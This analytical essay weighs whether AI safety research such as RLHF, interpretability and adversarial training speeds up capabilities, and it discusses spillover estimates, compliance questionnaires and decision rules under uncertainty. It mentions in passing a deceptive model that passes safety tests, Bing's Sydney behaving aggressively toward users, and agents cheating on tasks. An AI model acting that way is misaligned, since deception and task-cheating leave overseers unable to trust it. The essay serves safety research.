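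Adversarial training appeared to be free of spillovers but was later found to have one. It trains a model on inputs that an attacker has altered to cause mistakes. In vision models, resistance to the standard attack of this kind had a correlation of −41.8 per cent with accuracy, and adversarial training makes image classifiers less accurate on ordinary pictures. Yet Hendrycks and Mazeika report that other researchers later used it to improve the overall performance of pretrained language models. This spillover came from reusing the technique, so it could not have been predicted from a correlation between two properties of existing models.

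The two measurements that Hendrycks and Mazeika recommend come closer to testing for a spillover, because they compare a model with and without the new method. But they capture only the immediate effect on the tests the researcher runs. The original work on adversarial training would have passed, since it lowered accuracy on images. The measurements would also miss effects that come through investment and competition, which were Hendrycks's main objection to InstructGPT.

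Ren and colleagues doubt that researchers would keep to a convention of comparing methods on a fixed model. Early work on corruption robustness (how well models handle blurred or otherwise damaged images) used metrics that controlled for general capabilities, but later researchers drifted towards metrics that did not. Ren and colleagues would prefer benchmarks with the control built in, as it is in calibration error, but this isn't yet possible in every area. They left out transparency, anomaly detection and trojans because those areas lacked well-established benchmarks, so their figures can't be used to test Christiano's claim that interpretability often has sizeable effects on capabilities.

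### Whether a more usable product counts

Compliance can't be measured until people agree on what the rule forbids. Safety work can make a product more useful without making the underlying model better at reasoning or planning, and Christiano and Hendrycks disagreed about whether that should count as a spillover. This is hard to decide for work on honesty, truthfulness and robustness.

Truthfulness combines accuracy, calibration and honesty. Hendrycks says he chose honesty as the research goal to avoid spillovers, since training a model to be more accurate is capabilities research. Results from TruthfulQA support him, because this popular test of truthfulness ranked models much as tests of knowledge and reasoning do. But he admits that even honesty research carries some risk. A lie detector could reveal that a model knows things it doesn't normally show, and developers might use this to get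 more advanced behaviour out of it. He suggests that researchers might avoid this risk by studying how a model represents truth in general rather than querying what it knows.

Results for robustness tests split in a similar way. Resistance to attacks on a chatbot's safeguards had low or negative correlations with capabilities, while several older tests with altered or tricky text had high ones. Ren and colleagues call "dubious" the argument that robustness is a general capability because self-driving cars would be more widespread if they were more robust. Their correlations don't really refute this argument, because a car that makes fewer rare mistakes may sell much better while its average performance hardly changes, and those sales could bring more money into AI.

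The rule's proponents concede that even a pure gain in safety might bring dangerous AI sooner, because companies are more likely to deploy systems that people regard as safe. But they consider this effect very small compared with that of working on capabilities directly. They also think the same worry would count against talking about the dangers of AI, which draws attention and investment too. Christiano, who sees unreliability as a major obstacle to AI products, would presumably expect a larger effect than they do. Neither side put a number on it, though the rule depends on it heavily. Most successful safety research breaks the rule if usefulness to customers counts as a spillover. Otherwise, a project can comply fully and still attract the investment and competition that Hendrycks fears.

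His narrower definition also has difficult cases. Hendrycks recommends research on AI systems that could do original moral philosophy, perhaps well enough to write seminal papers. He argues that this need not improve research ability in general, and that skill with vague, abstract questions seems distinct from raw intelligence. But a system that could find the flaws in an ethical argument would have to reason well, and he lists reasoning as a general capability. He concedes that badly directed work in this area could have large spillovers, but he thinks researchers can limit them by using models' existing capabilities. He may be right, but this is a judgement about one area, and nobody has measured whether it holds.

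### X-Risk Sheets

Hendrycks and Mazeika also designed a questionnaire, the X-Risk Sheet, for researchers to fill in about their own papers. X-risk is short for existential risk, a risk of permanently destroying humanity's long-term potential. The sheet has 15 questions, some answered in writing and some by ticking boxes. One asks researchers to describe a way their work could speed up general capabilities or bring existential risks closer. Question 12 asks whether the work improves or helps research towards a long list of general abilities, including classification, efficiency, reasoning and planning.

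They published several completed sheets as examples. One is for Jiminy Cricket, a set of 25 text adventure games for measuring how morally an AI agent behaves, which Hendrycks and Mazeika had worked on themselves. To run their experiments in a reasonable time, the team changed a widely used software library to generate text from the language model GPT-2 more efficiently. They acknowledged in the sheet that this "contributes to general capabilities research". Question 12 lists efficiency, but they left the box empty, explaining that the change was a minor part of the work and that other tools already offered similar speed-ups.

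A second sheet covers another of their own projects, a method that trains anomaly detectors on varied examples of unusual data. They wrote that anomaly detection could contribute to active learning, in which a model helps choose the examples it learns from, and that this might raise general capabilities. They again left the box for question 12 empty because there had been little crossover so far. For the adversarial training paper, which other researchers wrote, they mentioned the later improvement in language models but called it a one-off with limited potential and said it was not part of the original work.

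These reasons are all sensible, but they are estimates of how large a spillover is, how likely it is, or whether somebody else would have produced it anyway. A researcher deciding case by case would weigh the same things, and the strong version of the rule was meant to keep such estimates out of the decision. On two of the three sheets, the people excusing the spillover had also written the paper. An outsider could reasonably have ticked the box for Jiminy Cricket, if only because question 12 has no exemption for small contributions.

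A later paper by Hendrycks, Mazeika and other researchers also includes a sheet, for a method of reading and steering what a language model represents internally. The team argued that the method did not broadly improve general capabilities, since it only nudged the behaviour of a fixed model. The harm they identified was that people might worry less about deceptive AI and race harder as a result. None of the tick-box questions about the balance between safety and capabilities would record this effect.

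The sheets make authors state their reasoning where others can challenge it, and Hendrycks and Mazeika say that no single answer is decisive. But when a sheet is used to test compliance, the strictness of the test depends on who fills it in. The rule's proponents have called precise rules fragile, because clever actors find loopholes in them, and have praised looser standards such as "be reasonable". They were writing about constraints on AI systems, but a researcher who wants to publish also has a motive to find loopholes.

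Two of the questionnaire's questions are also in tension. Question 8 is whether an approach trades off strongly against capabilities or economic usefulness. A "yes" counts against it, because companies under competitive pressure would probably not adopt it without regulation. Under Question 12, improving capabilities counts against a project too, so the ideal project would leave a model about as capable and useful as before. Hendrycks recommends work on making AI systems averse to gaining power. This work easily avoids spillovers because it restricts what a system can do, but he lists the loss of economic and military value as a large obstacle to its use.

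### A correlation cap as a condition of funding

*A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (Kapelko, 2026) proposes making measured compliance a condition for receiving money. An independent body would help competing AI developers share data, computing power and some technical discoveries. Developers would join voluntarily because the body would find compatible partners and handle agreements more cheaply than they could themselves. It would charge a fee for every deal and spend the proceeds on alignment research. The fee is a Pigouvian tax, which makes people pay for the harm their activity does to others, in this case the extra danger from developing powerful AI sooner.

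The scheme defeats itself if the research it funds speeds up AI too. In the model, F is the flow of fees into research and ρ is the share of its effect that leaks into capabilities:

growth in the rate of safety learning = α(1 − ρ)F

growth rate of capabilities = μ₀ + κρF

The constants α and κ say how effectively money turns into safety and into capabilities, and μ₀ is how fast capabilities would grow without the fund. Kapelko derives a critical level of leakage:

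ρ_crit = τΓα / (τΓα + L\*κ)

The critical level is higher when developers spend longer on safety research before deployment (τ) or when the leading developer is further from deploying (Γ), and lower when more safety learning remains to be done (L\*). For instance, if τΓα is three times L\*κ, ρ_crit is 0.75. At or above the critical level, safety research can't get far enough before the leader deploys, however much money is spent. In a more exact version of the model, any leakage eventually makes further spending counterproductive. Kapelko therefore wants the fund to support only projects whose measured correlation with capabilities stays under a public cap set safely below ρ_crit.

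He uses the correlation from *Safetywashing* for that measurement, but it is unsuitable. In his equations, ρ is a share between 0 and 1, whereas a Spearman correlation compares two orderings of models and can be negative. It does not measure what fraction of a grant will end up advancing capabilities. Each correlation is also specific to one benchmark, and a project can have several. Suppose the cap were 40 per cent and a researcher applied for money to correct the confidence of an existing language model. The fund would reject her if she measured her results by Brier score, which has a correlation of 95.5 per cent, but could fund the same work if she used calibration error, which has a correlation of 20.1 per cent. Applicants would soon learn to choose metrics with correlations below the cap.

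Kapelko acknowledges that some spillover may be impossible to screen out, and that there is no agreed way to decide which interpretability research favours safety. He argues that the scheme would still do no worse than current funding, which goes to alignment projects without any such test. But this comparison covers only how the research money is spent. By his own account, the deals that pay for the research bring powerful AI closer, so a fund whose screening failed could leave the world worse off than if the developers had never cooperated.

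## How much safety research speeds up AI development

Kapelko's fund would backfire only if enough of its money advanced capabilities. The wider case for avoiding such spillovers also depends on their size, and most of the available estimates come from Christiano. His estimates are rough guesses, but he states his inputs, so anyone who disagrees with one can change it and recalculate.

### Christiano's estimates

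Christiano's guess of under 1 per cent, from the exchange with Hendrycks, assumed that 10 per cent of AI researchers worked on safety. He thought an extra 10 per cent of people doing capabilities research would speed up progress by perhaps 3 per cent. The gain is smaller than 10 per cent because researchers get in one another's way and because progress also depends on computing power. Safety researchers aren't trying to speed anything up, so he put their effect lower still.

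He gave a fuller model in the discussion under *Don’t accelerate problems you’re trying to solve*, a 2023 post by the AI safety company Conjecture. It has three inputs:

- A is the number of researchers working on existential safety, divided by the total number of AI researchers. He suggested 1 or 10 per cent, depending on how broadly one defines safety work.
- B is how much these researchers speed up capabilities when they ignore spillovers, compared with what they would achieve by working on capabilities directly. His guess was 10 per cent.
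- C is the harm from speeding up capabilities by a month, divided by the benefit from speeding up safety research by a month. He suggested 10.

The harm from spillovers, as a share of the value of safety work, is then A × B × C. In one month, safety researchers produce a month of safety progress. If they had all worked on capabilities instead, they would have added A months of capabilities progress. Their safety work adds A × B months as a by-product, and multiplying by C converts this into months of safety research. The share is 1 per cent (0.01 × 0.1 × 10) if A is 1 per cent, and 10 per cent if A is 10 per cent.

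C is greater than 1 because faster progress leaves less time for everything that could make powerful AI safer, including preparation by governments and the rest of society. Setting C to 10 means assuming that safety research is a tenth of all this useful activity.

Christiano thought even these figures overstated the harm, because the calculation assumes that only capabilities research brings powerful AI closer. He thought that growth in computing power, experience with products and the training of new people also contributed, and that capabilities research accounted for less than 30 per cent of the progress. He estimated the harm at closer to 1 per cent of the value of safety work.

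He expected a much larger loss from avoiding spillovers. He guessed that giving up 30 per cent of possible safety topics would be at least two to four times as bad as cutting all safety output by 30 per cent, partly because people crowded into the remaining topics would duplicate one another's work. Taken literally, that is a loss of 60 to 120 per cent, but a loss above 100 per cent is possible only if the remaining work does harm.

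The loss is smaller if we assume that all topics are equally valuable, that the output of each grows with the square root of the number of people working on it, and that everyone on a forbidden topic moves to a permitted one. Total output then falls to √0.7 of its old level, a loss of 16 per cent. This is still more than the 10 per cent at the top of Christiano's range, and researchers would save the whole 10 per cent only if every spillover came from the forbidden topics. The loss would shrink further if, as Hendrycks believes, many of the best topics have no spillovers.

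### What the result depends on

The table varies the inputs. The fourth column is the share of progress towards powerful AI that comes from capabilities research.

| A | B | C | Share due to research | Harm as a share of the value of safety work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 10 | 100% | 1% |
| 10% | 10% | 10 | 100% | 10% |
| 10% | 10% | 10 | 30% | 3% |
| 10% | 100% | 10 | 30% | 30% |
| 10% | 100% | 30 | 30% | 90% |
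| 10% | 1,000% | 10 | 30% | 300% |

Christiano saw B as the main disagreement. He thought many people in the safety community put it closer to 100 per cent, and closer to 1,000 per cent for what they considered good alignment work. He wrote that spillovers would be worth thinking about at 100 per cent and would be a major consideration in choosing projects at 1,000 per cent. A value above 100 per cent means people speed up capabilities more by accident than they would on purpose. That is hard to believe of a whole field, unless concern about safety leads researchers to useful ideas that others miss.

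A very large spillover is easier to believe of a single project. If one safety project in a hundred has a B of 1,000 per cent and the rest have no spillover, the average B is still 10 per cent. But with A at 10 per cent and C at 10, that one project does ten times as much harm as good, or three times as much after the correction for research's share. Christiano's estimate is therefore a good reason not to worry about spillovers in general, but a weak reason to go ahead with a project that looks likely to have a very large one. He made a similar point, saying that the details of a particular case could overturn the general expectation.

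C is also uncertain. Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued that alignment research has to proceed in sequence, while capabilities researchers can work in parallel. If so, losing time would be especially harmful, because adding more safety researchers couldn't make up for it. Christiano disagreed and thought Soares had offered no real evidence, but he expected C to rise as more of the world began to prepare for AI.

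The estimate also assumes that safety work makes AI safer. If a project delivers only a tenth of the expected safety benefit, harm that was estimated at 10 per cent of the benefit becomes equal to all of it. Christiano suspected that much of the argument about spillovers was really about whether the research improves safety. He thought critics who believe a line of research doesn't help should say so, because the work would then be a poor choice even without spillovers.

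### RLHF and ChatGPT

RLHF is the obvious candidate for a safety project that sped up AI development by an unusually large amount. Christiano's "wild" guess was that his work on RLHF and early language models at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020 had put him among the hundred people who did most to speed up AI, though not among the top ten. He also guessed that this work had raised the rate of progress by a few tenths of a per cent and brought powerful AI forward by a few days. The two estimates are consistent, since 0.3 per cent of four years is about four days.

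Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, thought the effect was far larger. He called RLHF approximately the only difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3. He estimated that ChatGPT had done as much for capabilities research as $10 billion of extra investment, by starting a race between Google and Microsoft and raising OpenAI's valuation, and he credited RLHF with most of this.

Christiano found the figure unreasonable. He argued that people could make similar claims about many other events, such as the founding of OpenAI, Google's decision not to scale up its language models aggressively and Microsoft's willingness to invest, and that together these effects would exceed the total amount AI investment could have varied. He also thought the public would have noticed how good language models were by the release of GPT-4 at the latest, which would mean that ChatGPT mostly made investment happen sooner.

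Habryka then explained his numbers. He put total AI investment in 2023 at $200–500 billion, including internal spending at companies like Google. He guessed that it could easily vary by half from year to year, and that half of this variation depended on which products succeeded. By these estimates, product success accounted for $50–125 billion of the variation, and ChatGPT's $10 billion would be 8 to 20 per cent of that.

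With investment defined so broadly, Christiano was willing to accept the $10 billion figure, or 2–5 per cent of the total. He thought an increase of that size might bring powerful AI forward by one or two weeks, or by less than a week if it lasted only a year. Overall, he estimated that AI would have arrived one to four weeks later if OpenAI had never released ChatGPT. Habryka estimated 8 to 16 weeks. He thought the money that ChatGPT attracted was three to five times as harmful as ordinary AI investment, because more of it would go directly towards general AI, and he saw some chance that ChatGPT had made the race much worse. He was even more worried about the number of companies entering the field, which he expected to make regulation harder.

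Christiano and Habryka ended up roughly agreeing on the amount of money but disagreeing about how much it would speed up AI development. This part of their dispute has little to do with RLHF. Multiplying Christiano's one or two weeks by Habryka's three to five gives 3 to 10 weeks, and the chance of a much worse race accounts for most of the rest.

Both estimates are also for the release of a product, rather than the research behind it. The effect of the research depends on how much of ChatGPT's success came from RLHF and how soon someone else would have done the same work. Habryka credited RLHF with at least half of ChatGPT's impact, which would be a speedup of four to eight weeks before accounting for what others would have done anyway. Christiano thought OpenAI could have had a very similar success by training the model on examples of good conversations, so he would credit RLHF with much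 less.

The evidence at the time was thin. Christiano relied on comparisons between a model trained on examples and one trained with RLHF, but OpenAI may have used different underlying data for the two. The blog post *InstructGPT, and the arrival of RLHF* recommended the research even to people interested only in capabilities, because a model with 1.3 billion parameters had matched one with 175 billion. But that comparison measured which answers people preferred, and a small model can win by following instructions better, without knowing more or reasoning better than the large one.

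In February 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, behaved aggressively towards users. Habryka cited a guess by the writer Gwern Branwen that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF, and argued that, if so, the next-best method had produced something commercially unviable. Another commenter replied that Microsoft had probably done the training badly, since Sydney repeated itself a great deal and earlier models without RLHF did not. Habryka conceded that poor data could explain the problem, but doubted it. The episode suggests that RLHF was valuable for preventing bad behaviour in a public chatbot, a benefit that could easily be missed in a comparison of average answers.

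Christiano expected that John Schulman, whose team built ChatGPT, would have developed RLHF or something equally good even without Christiano's work. Schulman specialised in reinforcement learning and had turned to language models after GPT-3's success. Habryka answered that Schulman was concerned about safety and might have avoided working on RLHF if someone had persuaded him that it was removing an obstacle to commercial use. Habryka wanted to see teams with no connection to Christiano develop the method independently. Besides OpenAI, the only laboratory he knew of with its own RLHF system was Anthropic, where many of the staff had come from OpenAI.

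Habryka was right that such examples were missing before ChatGPT, but that is weak evidence of how long they would have stayed missing afterwards. Once companies were competing to sell chatbots, they had strong reasons to find a way to make the chatbots behave well. The early research probably saved them some months of work on one part of building a chatbot. That would be a larger effect than most safety projects have, but much smaller than the whole effect of ChatGPT.

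### Interpretability and the H3 architecture

Hendrycks considered interpretability reliably beneficial and could not name a case in which it had made a state-of-the-art model more accurate. Christiano thought safety research was especially likely to advance capabilities when researchers learned something meaningful about how models work.

Another participant in the thread expected interpretability to help people invent better architectures, and cited H3, a language-model design from December 2022. Most language models use attention, a mechanism that compares each word with the words before it and needs a lot of computation on long texts. H3's designers wanted an alternative that needed less. They tested existing alternatives on small artificial tasks, including one based on "induction heads", components that interpretability researchers had found inside language models. An induction head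 finds an earlier occurrence of the current word and predicts that whatever followed it then will follow again. The existing alternatives did poorly on such tasks, so the designers built H3 to handle them, and it performed nearly as well as attention on ordinary text.

This is a real spillover. Interpretability researchers explained something that attention does well, and engineers used the explanation to test a replacement for attention. The kind of measurement Hendrycks recommends would have missed it, because the interpretability researchers were studying models and had no new method to compare with an old one. But H3 was a research model, far smaller than the leading systems of its day, so Hendrycks's claim about state-of-the-art models still stood. Some of H3's design carried over into Mamba, a better-known architecture published a year later.

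Christiano didn't think such ideas had much effect on the pace of AI. He agreed that safety researchers had plenty of ideas more interesting than making models bigger, but said that capabilities researchers did too, and that the field consistently overrated clever ideas compared with spending money on larger models. This seems to conflict with his warning that interpretability has spillovers, but the two views are compatible if interpretability mostly makes products more useful and has little effect on when powerful AI arrives.

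He thought that people concerned about safety had sped up AI almost entirely by correcting this mistake, above all when OpenAI trained GPT-3. They did that deliberately, expecting a large advance in capabilities. Estimates of the speedup from deliberate decisions tend to be larger. One commenter guessed in 2023 that Anthropic's existence had already sped up AI by three to five months through competition with OpenAI.

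### Why a small push doesn't grow into a large one

Conjecture objected that even a small advance can have large consequences later, because progress builds on itself. The post illustrates this with two exponential curves, one of which starts slightly higher and reaches the level of a "lethal" AI much sooner.

The graph is misleading. Suppose that capability C grows exponentially:

C(t) = C₀eᵏᵗ

If capability C grows exponentially at rate k, a discovery that multiplies C by m brings every later milestone forward by ln(m)/k, regardless of when it happens. If capability doubles every year, for example, a discovery that doubles it saves exactly one year. The time saved stays constant even though the difference in capability with and without the discovery keeps growing.

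Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at DeepMind, pointed out that the "small" increase in the graph brought the final date forward by a third to a half of the remaining time. To have such an effect, one discovery would have to match everything the rest of the field achieved in that period. As a simpler method, he proposed estimating how long everyone else would have taken to make the same progress. If progress is exponential, the discovery brings the final date forward by only that amount of time.

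Conjecture replied that it had meant the graph only as an illustration of compounding, and gave the example of a discovery that attracts $2 billion of investment and grows by 20 per cent a year. After ten years, the $2 billion grows to $12.4 billion. But if total investment starts at $100 billion and grows at the same rate, it reaches $619 billion. The discovery's contribution stays at 2 per cent of the total throughout, equal to about 40 days of growth.

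The same reasoning covers more than exponentials. If the speed of progress depends only on the current level of capability, so that dC/dt = f(C), the time needed to get from C₀ to a dangerous level C* is

T = ∫ dC / f(C), taken from C₀ to C*

A discovery that skips part of this range saves the time the field would have spent there and doesn't change how long the rest takes. Early discoveries can still save more time than late ones. If each doubling takes half as long as the one before, say four years, then two, then one, skipping the first saves four years and skipping the third saves only one. Doublings could speed up like this if AI systems do more and more of the AI research.

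A small advance in capabilities can grow into a larger shift in dates only if it changes something besides the current level of capability. ChatGPT plausibly did, by making investors and rival companies willing to spend more. This is a better argument for Conjecture's conclusion than its graph, but it depends on how much more they were willing to spend because of ChatGPT, and Christiano and Habryka disagreed about that.

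### The overhang argument

Christiano thought the speedup from an early push might even shrink over time, because the push would reduce the capability overhang (abilities that existing models or hardware could support but nobody has yet drawn out). If researchers avoid making AI more useful, he argued, people will underestimate it for longer, and progress will speed up more abruptly when they realise their mistake. He would also prefer the first training runs for transformative AI to cost $10 billion rather than $1 billion, because a world already spending that much would have less room to increase spending suddenly.

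He gave the example of an advance that makes AI look as good today as it would otherwise have looked in a year. Powerful AI might then arrive only half a year sooner, because companies still need time to build up computing power, train people and develop products. The world loses a year now and regains half a year later. If a later year is worth twice as much for safety, the loss and the gain cancel out.

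In general, if the world loses L years now and regains a fraction r of them later, and each later year is worth w times as much as a year now, the net cost is

L × (1 − r × w)

If half the lost time comes back later (r = 1/2) and later years are worth twice as much (w = 2), the advance does no net harm. If only a quarter comes back, half the harm remains. If half comes back and later years are worth four times as much, the advance does more good than harm. Christiano thought w was high because people close to dangerous systems can study the real problems. He thought most of the safety community's work in 2023 was at most a tenth as valuable as work done closer to a catastrophe would be.

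He thought faster AI progress had probably been beneficial until around GPT-3 and had been harmful on balance since then. In his view, the overhang effect offset much of this harm, but not all of it. He also said that faster progress in 2023 might, in hindsight, turn out to have been useful.

Conjecture answered that nobody can remove an overhang without discovering capabilities sooner. Its example was chain-of-thought prompting, or asking a model to write out its reasoning step by step. According to the post, a small group around the text game AI Dungeon knew the technique for a few years before it spread, and this delay drastically slowed progress. Christiano thought the delay had made almost no difference, because the technique became popular about when models became good enough to benefit from it. Conjecture also warned that nobody knows which abilities are safe to draw out of which model.

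Another commenter argued that closing an overhang is clearly good only if somebody was almost certain to close it anyway and closing it early does not lead to further advances. The second condition fails when an impressive demonstration attracts money, or when researchers use the extra time with better models to find new ideas. In the extreme case where the overhang is the only thing holding back dangerous AI, closing it would be a disaster.

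There is a little evidence on how much of the lost time is regained. A researcher at AI Impacts, a group that studies the pace of technological progress, reported that unpublished work on past trends in AI and other technologies showed no sign of slower progress after large advances. If that pattern holds, r would be close to zero, but the data were few and had not been analysed rigorously. Gan (2026) reports in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* that Anthropic's spending on computing power doubled about every six months from mid-2025 to mid-2026. If the boom after ChatGPT had used up growth that would otherwise have come later, one would expect slower growth than this. This doesn't refute Christiano, since spending might have grown even faster from a lower starting point, but half a year regained for every year lost now looks optimistic.

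### The estimates in 2026

Christiano counted researchers, but computing power may now be a better measure of effort, especially where AI systems do part of the research. Gan cites Anthropic figures in which safety accounted for about 6 per cent of the company's research compute in one week of 2026. This is one week at one company that emphasises safety, so the industry average could be quite different. The figure falls within Christiano's range for A and near the bottom of another of his forecasts, that 5 to 50 per cent of AI investment would eventually go to alignment, depending on how severe the risk appeared. Gabriel Alfour of Conjecture had expected 1 to 5 per cent.

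Gan's model can be used to check the size of the problem separately. It covers an 18-month period that begins when AI can automate coding and ends when it outperforms top human experts. In the model, a company uses half of its compute for capabilities research, 5 per cent for safety and 45 per cent for customers. Computing power keeps growing, so even halving the share for capabilities research delays the end of the period by only 4.1 months. Doubling the share for safety raises the rate of safety learning by about a fifth.

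If this extra safety work also makes capabilities research 1 per cent faster, then by Gan's equations the period becomes about three days shorter, and the lost time cancels roughly a twentieth of the extra safety knowledge. If the speed-up is 10 per cent, the period shrinks by about a month, and between a third and a half of the extra knowledge is lost. The calculation leaves out one benefit of a shorter period, which is less time exposed to dangerous systems. The results are only illustrative, because Gan took many of the inputs from a scenario by the AI Futures Project and assumed others. On these figures, a 1 per cent speed-up is tolerable, as Christiano holds, but the loss of safety knowledge grows quickly if his guess is too low.

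Gan also finds that a regulator loses little by fixing the division of compute before knowing how productive safety research will be, unless safety work advances capabilities as well. So the size of these spillovers matters even to someone who already favours a fixed rule.

Reinforcement learning has become much more important to capabilities since Christiano and Habryka argued. DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025, learned to work through long problems largely from automatic rewards for correct answers in mathematics and programming. Developers still use human preferences to make models helpful and to teach them what to refuse, but human ratings were not the main source of this advance in reasoning. It is debatable how much of the advance counts as a spillover from RLHF. The early safety teams showed that reinforcement learning could improve large language models and built some of the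 first tools for it. But rewarding a model for correct answers is a fairly obvious step for anyone who already works on reinforcement learning, and companies had strong reasons to try it. Christiano's estimate of a few days looks too confident, but the history doesn't support crediting RLHF researchers with the whole development.

Automation makes B harder to guess. Chan and colleagues note that there is little data on whether AI tools raise safety teams' productivity as much as other teams'. If the tools help capabilities teams more, safety's share of the useful work falls, even if its share of staff stays the same. Some safety research may also have larger spillovers than before. For example, a method that stops an AI agent from cheating on its task makes the agent both safer and more useful as a capabilities researcher. Chan and colleagues also point out that limits on computing power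 would hold back some of the resulting acceleration.

Christiano's formula can take some of these changes into account. Suppose A is 6 per cent, B is still 10 per cent, C has tripled to 30 because the dangerous period is closer, and capabilities research still accounts for 30 per cent of progress towards powerful AI. The harm is then about 5 per cent of the value of safety work, which is several times Christiano's preferred figure but still small. Giving up a large share of safety topics to avoid that harm would not be worthwhile. If B is instead 100 per cent, the harm is 54 per cent, and some projects with average safety benefits and above-average spillovers would do more harm than good.

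The old conclusion therefore still holds for typical safety research, as long as B is well below 100 per cent. Nobody has measured B. Chan and colleagues recommend that companies compare progress in automating safety and capabilities research, using tests of AI systems and surveys of staff, or controlled trials where they can afford them. Such data would show which kind of research AI helps more. To estimate B, companies would also have to record how often capabilities teams use the results of safety research, and judge how long those teams would have needed to produce the results themselves.

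## What uncertainty about downstream effects supports

Uncertainty is the first reason Hendrycks lists for a fixed rule. Christiano's B is a guess even as an average over all safety researchers, and a guess about a single project is less reliable. It is less clear how a researcher should respond. She could act on her best guess, or look for a choice that turns out tolerably under many guesses. Neither approach directly supports a ban, because she is also uncertain about what happens if she holds back.

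### Risk, deep uncertainty and cluelessness

Someone who bets on a roulette wheel faces ordinary risk. She doesn't know where the ball will land, but she knows the possible outcomes and their probabilities, so she can calculate the expected value of a bet. Under deep uncertainty, people can list what might happen but can't say how likely each possibility is, or they can't even complete the list. *Tough enough?* (Mogensen and Thorstad, 2022) describes a scale of such cases, which ends with people who don't know that there is anything they don't know. The inventors of adversarial training were perhaps close to that end of the scale, since they could hardly have foreseen its later use in language models.

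Cluelessness is uncertainty about the total consequences of an act, including those in the distant future. The philosopher James Lenman argued in 2000 that it is a serious problem for judging acts by their results. Greaves illustrates it in *Cluelessness* with a person who stops to help an old lady across the road. The pause delays other people by a few seconds, which changes who meets whom and which children they conceive. Those children's lives will matter far more than the help did. We also cannot expect such effects to cancel out. If each of n independent effects makes the world better or worse by one unit, with equal probability, the typical size of the total grows with the square root of n. For 10,000 effects, it is about 80 units.

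Greaves thinks this kind of cluelessness is harmless in practice. For every story in which helping the old lady leads to a dictator in the next century, there is an equally plausible one in which not helping her does, so the two cancel in expected value even though the actual effects won't. This reasoning relies on a principle of indifference, which assigns equal probability to possibilities when the evidence favours none of them. Lenman rejected the principle, and an unrestricted version does lead to contradictions. For example, it gives a book of unknown colour a one-half probability of being red if the options are "red" and "not red", but a much lower probability if the options are a list of colours. Greaves replies that some restricted version must be right, since people rely on one whenever they interpret a medical trial. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* disputes her distinction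 between harmless and troubling cases, and concludes that the problem is worse than she believes.

The troubling cases, which Greaves calls complex cluelessness, have no such symmetry. There are reasons to expect one act to have much better long-run effects, different reasons to expect the same of its alternative, and no clear way to weigh them. Her example is a charity that gives out bednets to prevent malaria. Saving children's lives affects population size, and there are serious arguments both that this effect is good and that it is bad.

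Research with possible spillovers fits this description. An interpretability project might help developers catch a deceptive model, or help engineers build a stronger one, as the work on induction heads did for the designers of H3. Greaves explores the idea that people in such a position should hold a set of probability estimates instead of one. Suppose some estimates in the set favour the project and others favour leaving it alone. Under a permissive rule, an option is acceptable unless some alternative has a higher expected value on every estimate, so the researcher may choose either. Under a strict rule, an option is acceptable only if no alternative has a higher expected value on any estimate, so neither option is acceptable. Leaving the project alone has no special status under either rule.

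### Robust satisficing and minimax regret

Robert Lempert and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, developed Robust Decision Making, a method for problems without agreed probabilities. Analysts simulate many possible futures and look for the conditions under which each policy fails. Mogensen and Thorstad describe a case in which Robalino and Lempert compared a carbon tax, a subsidy for energy-efficient technology and a combination of the two, using 1,611 sets of assumptions about the climate and the economy. The combination did better than the tax alone when both severe climate damage and certain market failures were at least moderately likely.

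The main argument for the method is that a policy can be best on someone's best guess and disastrous on another guess that the evidence doesn't exclude. The philosopher John Broome, writing about climate policy, nevertheless recommends choosing the most sensible probabilities one can and maximising expected value. Christiano estimates the harm from spillovers in the way Broome recommends, and the estimate's dependence on B is the kind of weakness that Lempert's approach is meant to address.

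Lempert and his colleagues often recommend robust satisficing, which means choosing the option that gives an acceptable result across the widest range of scenarios. Schwartz, Ben-Haim and Dacso (2011), in *What Makes A Good Decision?*, propose it as a replacement for maximising expected value when probabilities are unreliable. An older rule, minimax regret, is to choose the option whose largest regret in any scenario is smallest. An option's regret in a given scenario is the gap between its result and the best result any available option would have achieved there.

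Suppose a researcher is deciding whether to study planning in language models and publish her findings. Her alternative is a more modest project with no spillover into capabilities. The table uses invented values for how good each outcome is, and 0 or more counts as acceptable.

| Scenario | Result of project | Result of alternative | Regret of project | Regret of alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
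| Safety teams use the findings | 6 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| Nobody uses the findings | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Engineers use the findings to speed up AI | −6 | 2 | 8 | 0 |
| A company releases a deceptive model that the findings would have exposed | 6 | −6 | 0 | 12 |

If she hasn't thought of the deceptive model, robust satisficing and minimax regret both favor the alternative. The alternative is acceptable in all three remaining scenarios, while the project is acceptable in two, and the alternative's largest regret is 4, compared with 8 for the project. Once she adds the deceptive model, the alternative's largest regret rises to 12, so minimax regret favors the project. Robust satisficing gives a tie, because each option is acceptable in three of the four scenarios.

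She can break the tie in either direction without learning anything new. If she lists the deceptive model twice, once as a company's product and once as a government's, the project is acceptable in four scenarios out of five and the alternative in three. If she instead raises the standard for an acceptable result from 0 to 1, the alternative comes out ahead, because the project's result is then unacceptable when nobody uses the findings.

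Splitting a scenario doesn't change which option minimax regret favours, but adding another option can. Suppose she could also design tests for dangerous abilities. The tests would be worth 8 if engineers sped up AI, and 0 if either safety teams or nobody used her findings. They would be worth −10 in the scenario with the deceptive model, because it would pass them and give the company false confidence. Their largest regret is 16, so she shouldn't choose them. But they raise the best available result in the scenario where engineers speed up AI, which increases the project's regret there from 8 to 14. The alternative's largest regret is still 12, so minimax regret now favours it over the project, although the values of both are unchanged.

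Mogensen and Thorstad compare this to an election in which a losing candidate changes who wins. Lempert and his colleagues usually define acceptable performance by regret. Mogensen and Thorstad prefer a version of robust satisficing with a fixed standard for what is acceptable, which avoids the problem. A fixed standard also suits catastrophes better. If the planet became uninhabitable and nobody could have prevented it, every option would have zero regret, but the outcome would be no less catastrophic.

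A fixed standard doesn't solve the problem of counting, however. Preferring the option that succeeds in more scenarios in effect treats the scenarios as equally likely, but the method was supposed to avoid probabilities. Mogensen and Thorstad find this objection hard to evade. They see more hope in counting the probability estimates on which an option does acceptably, since there may be no single correct estimate.

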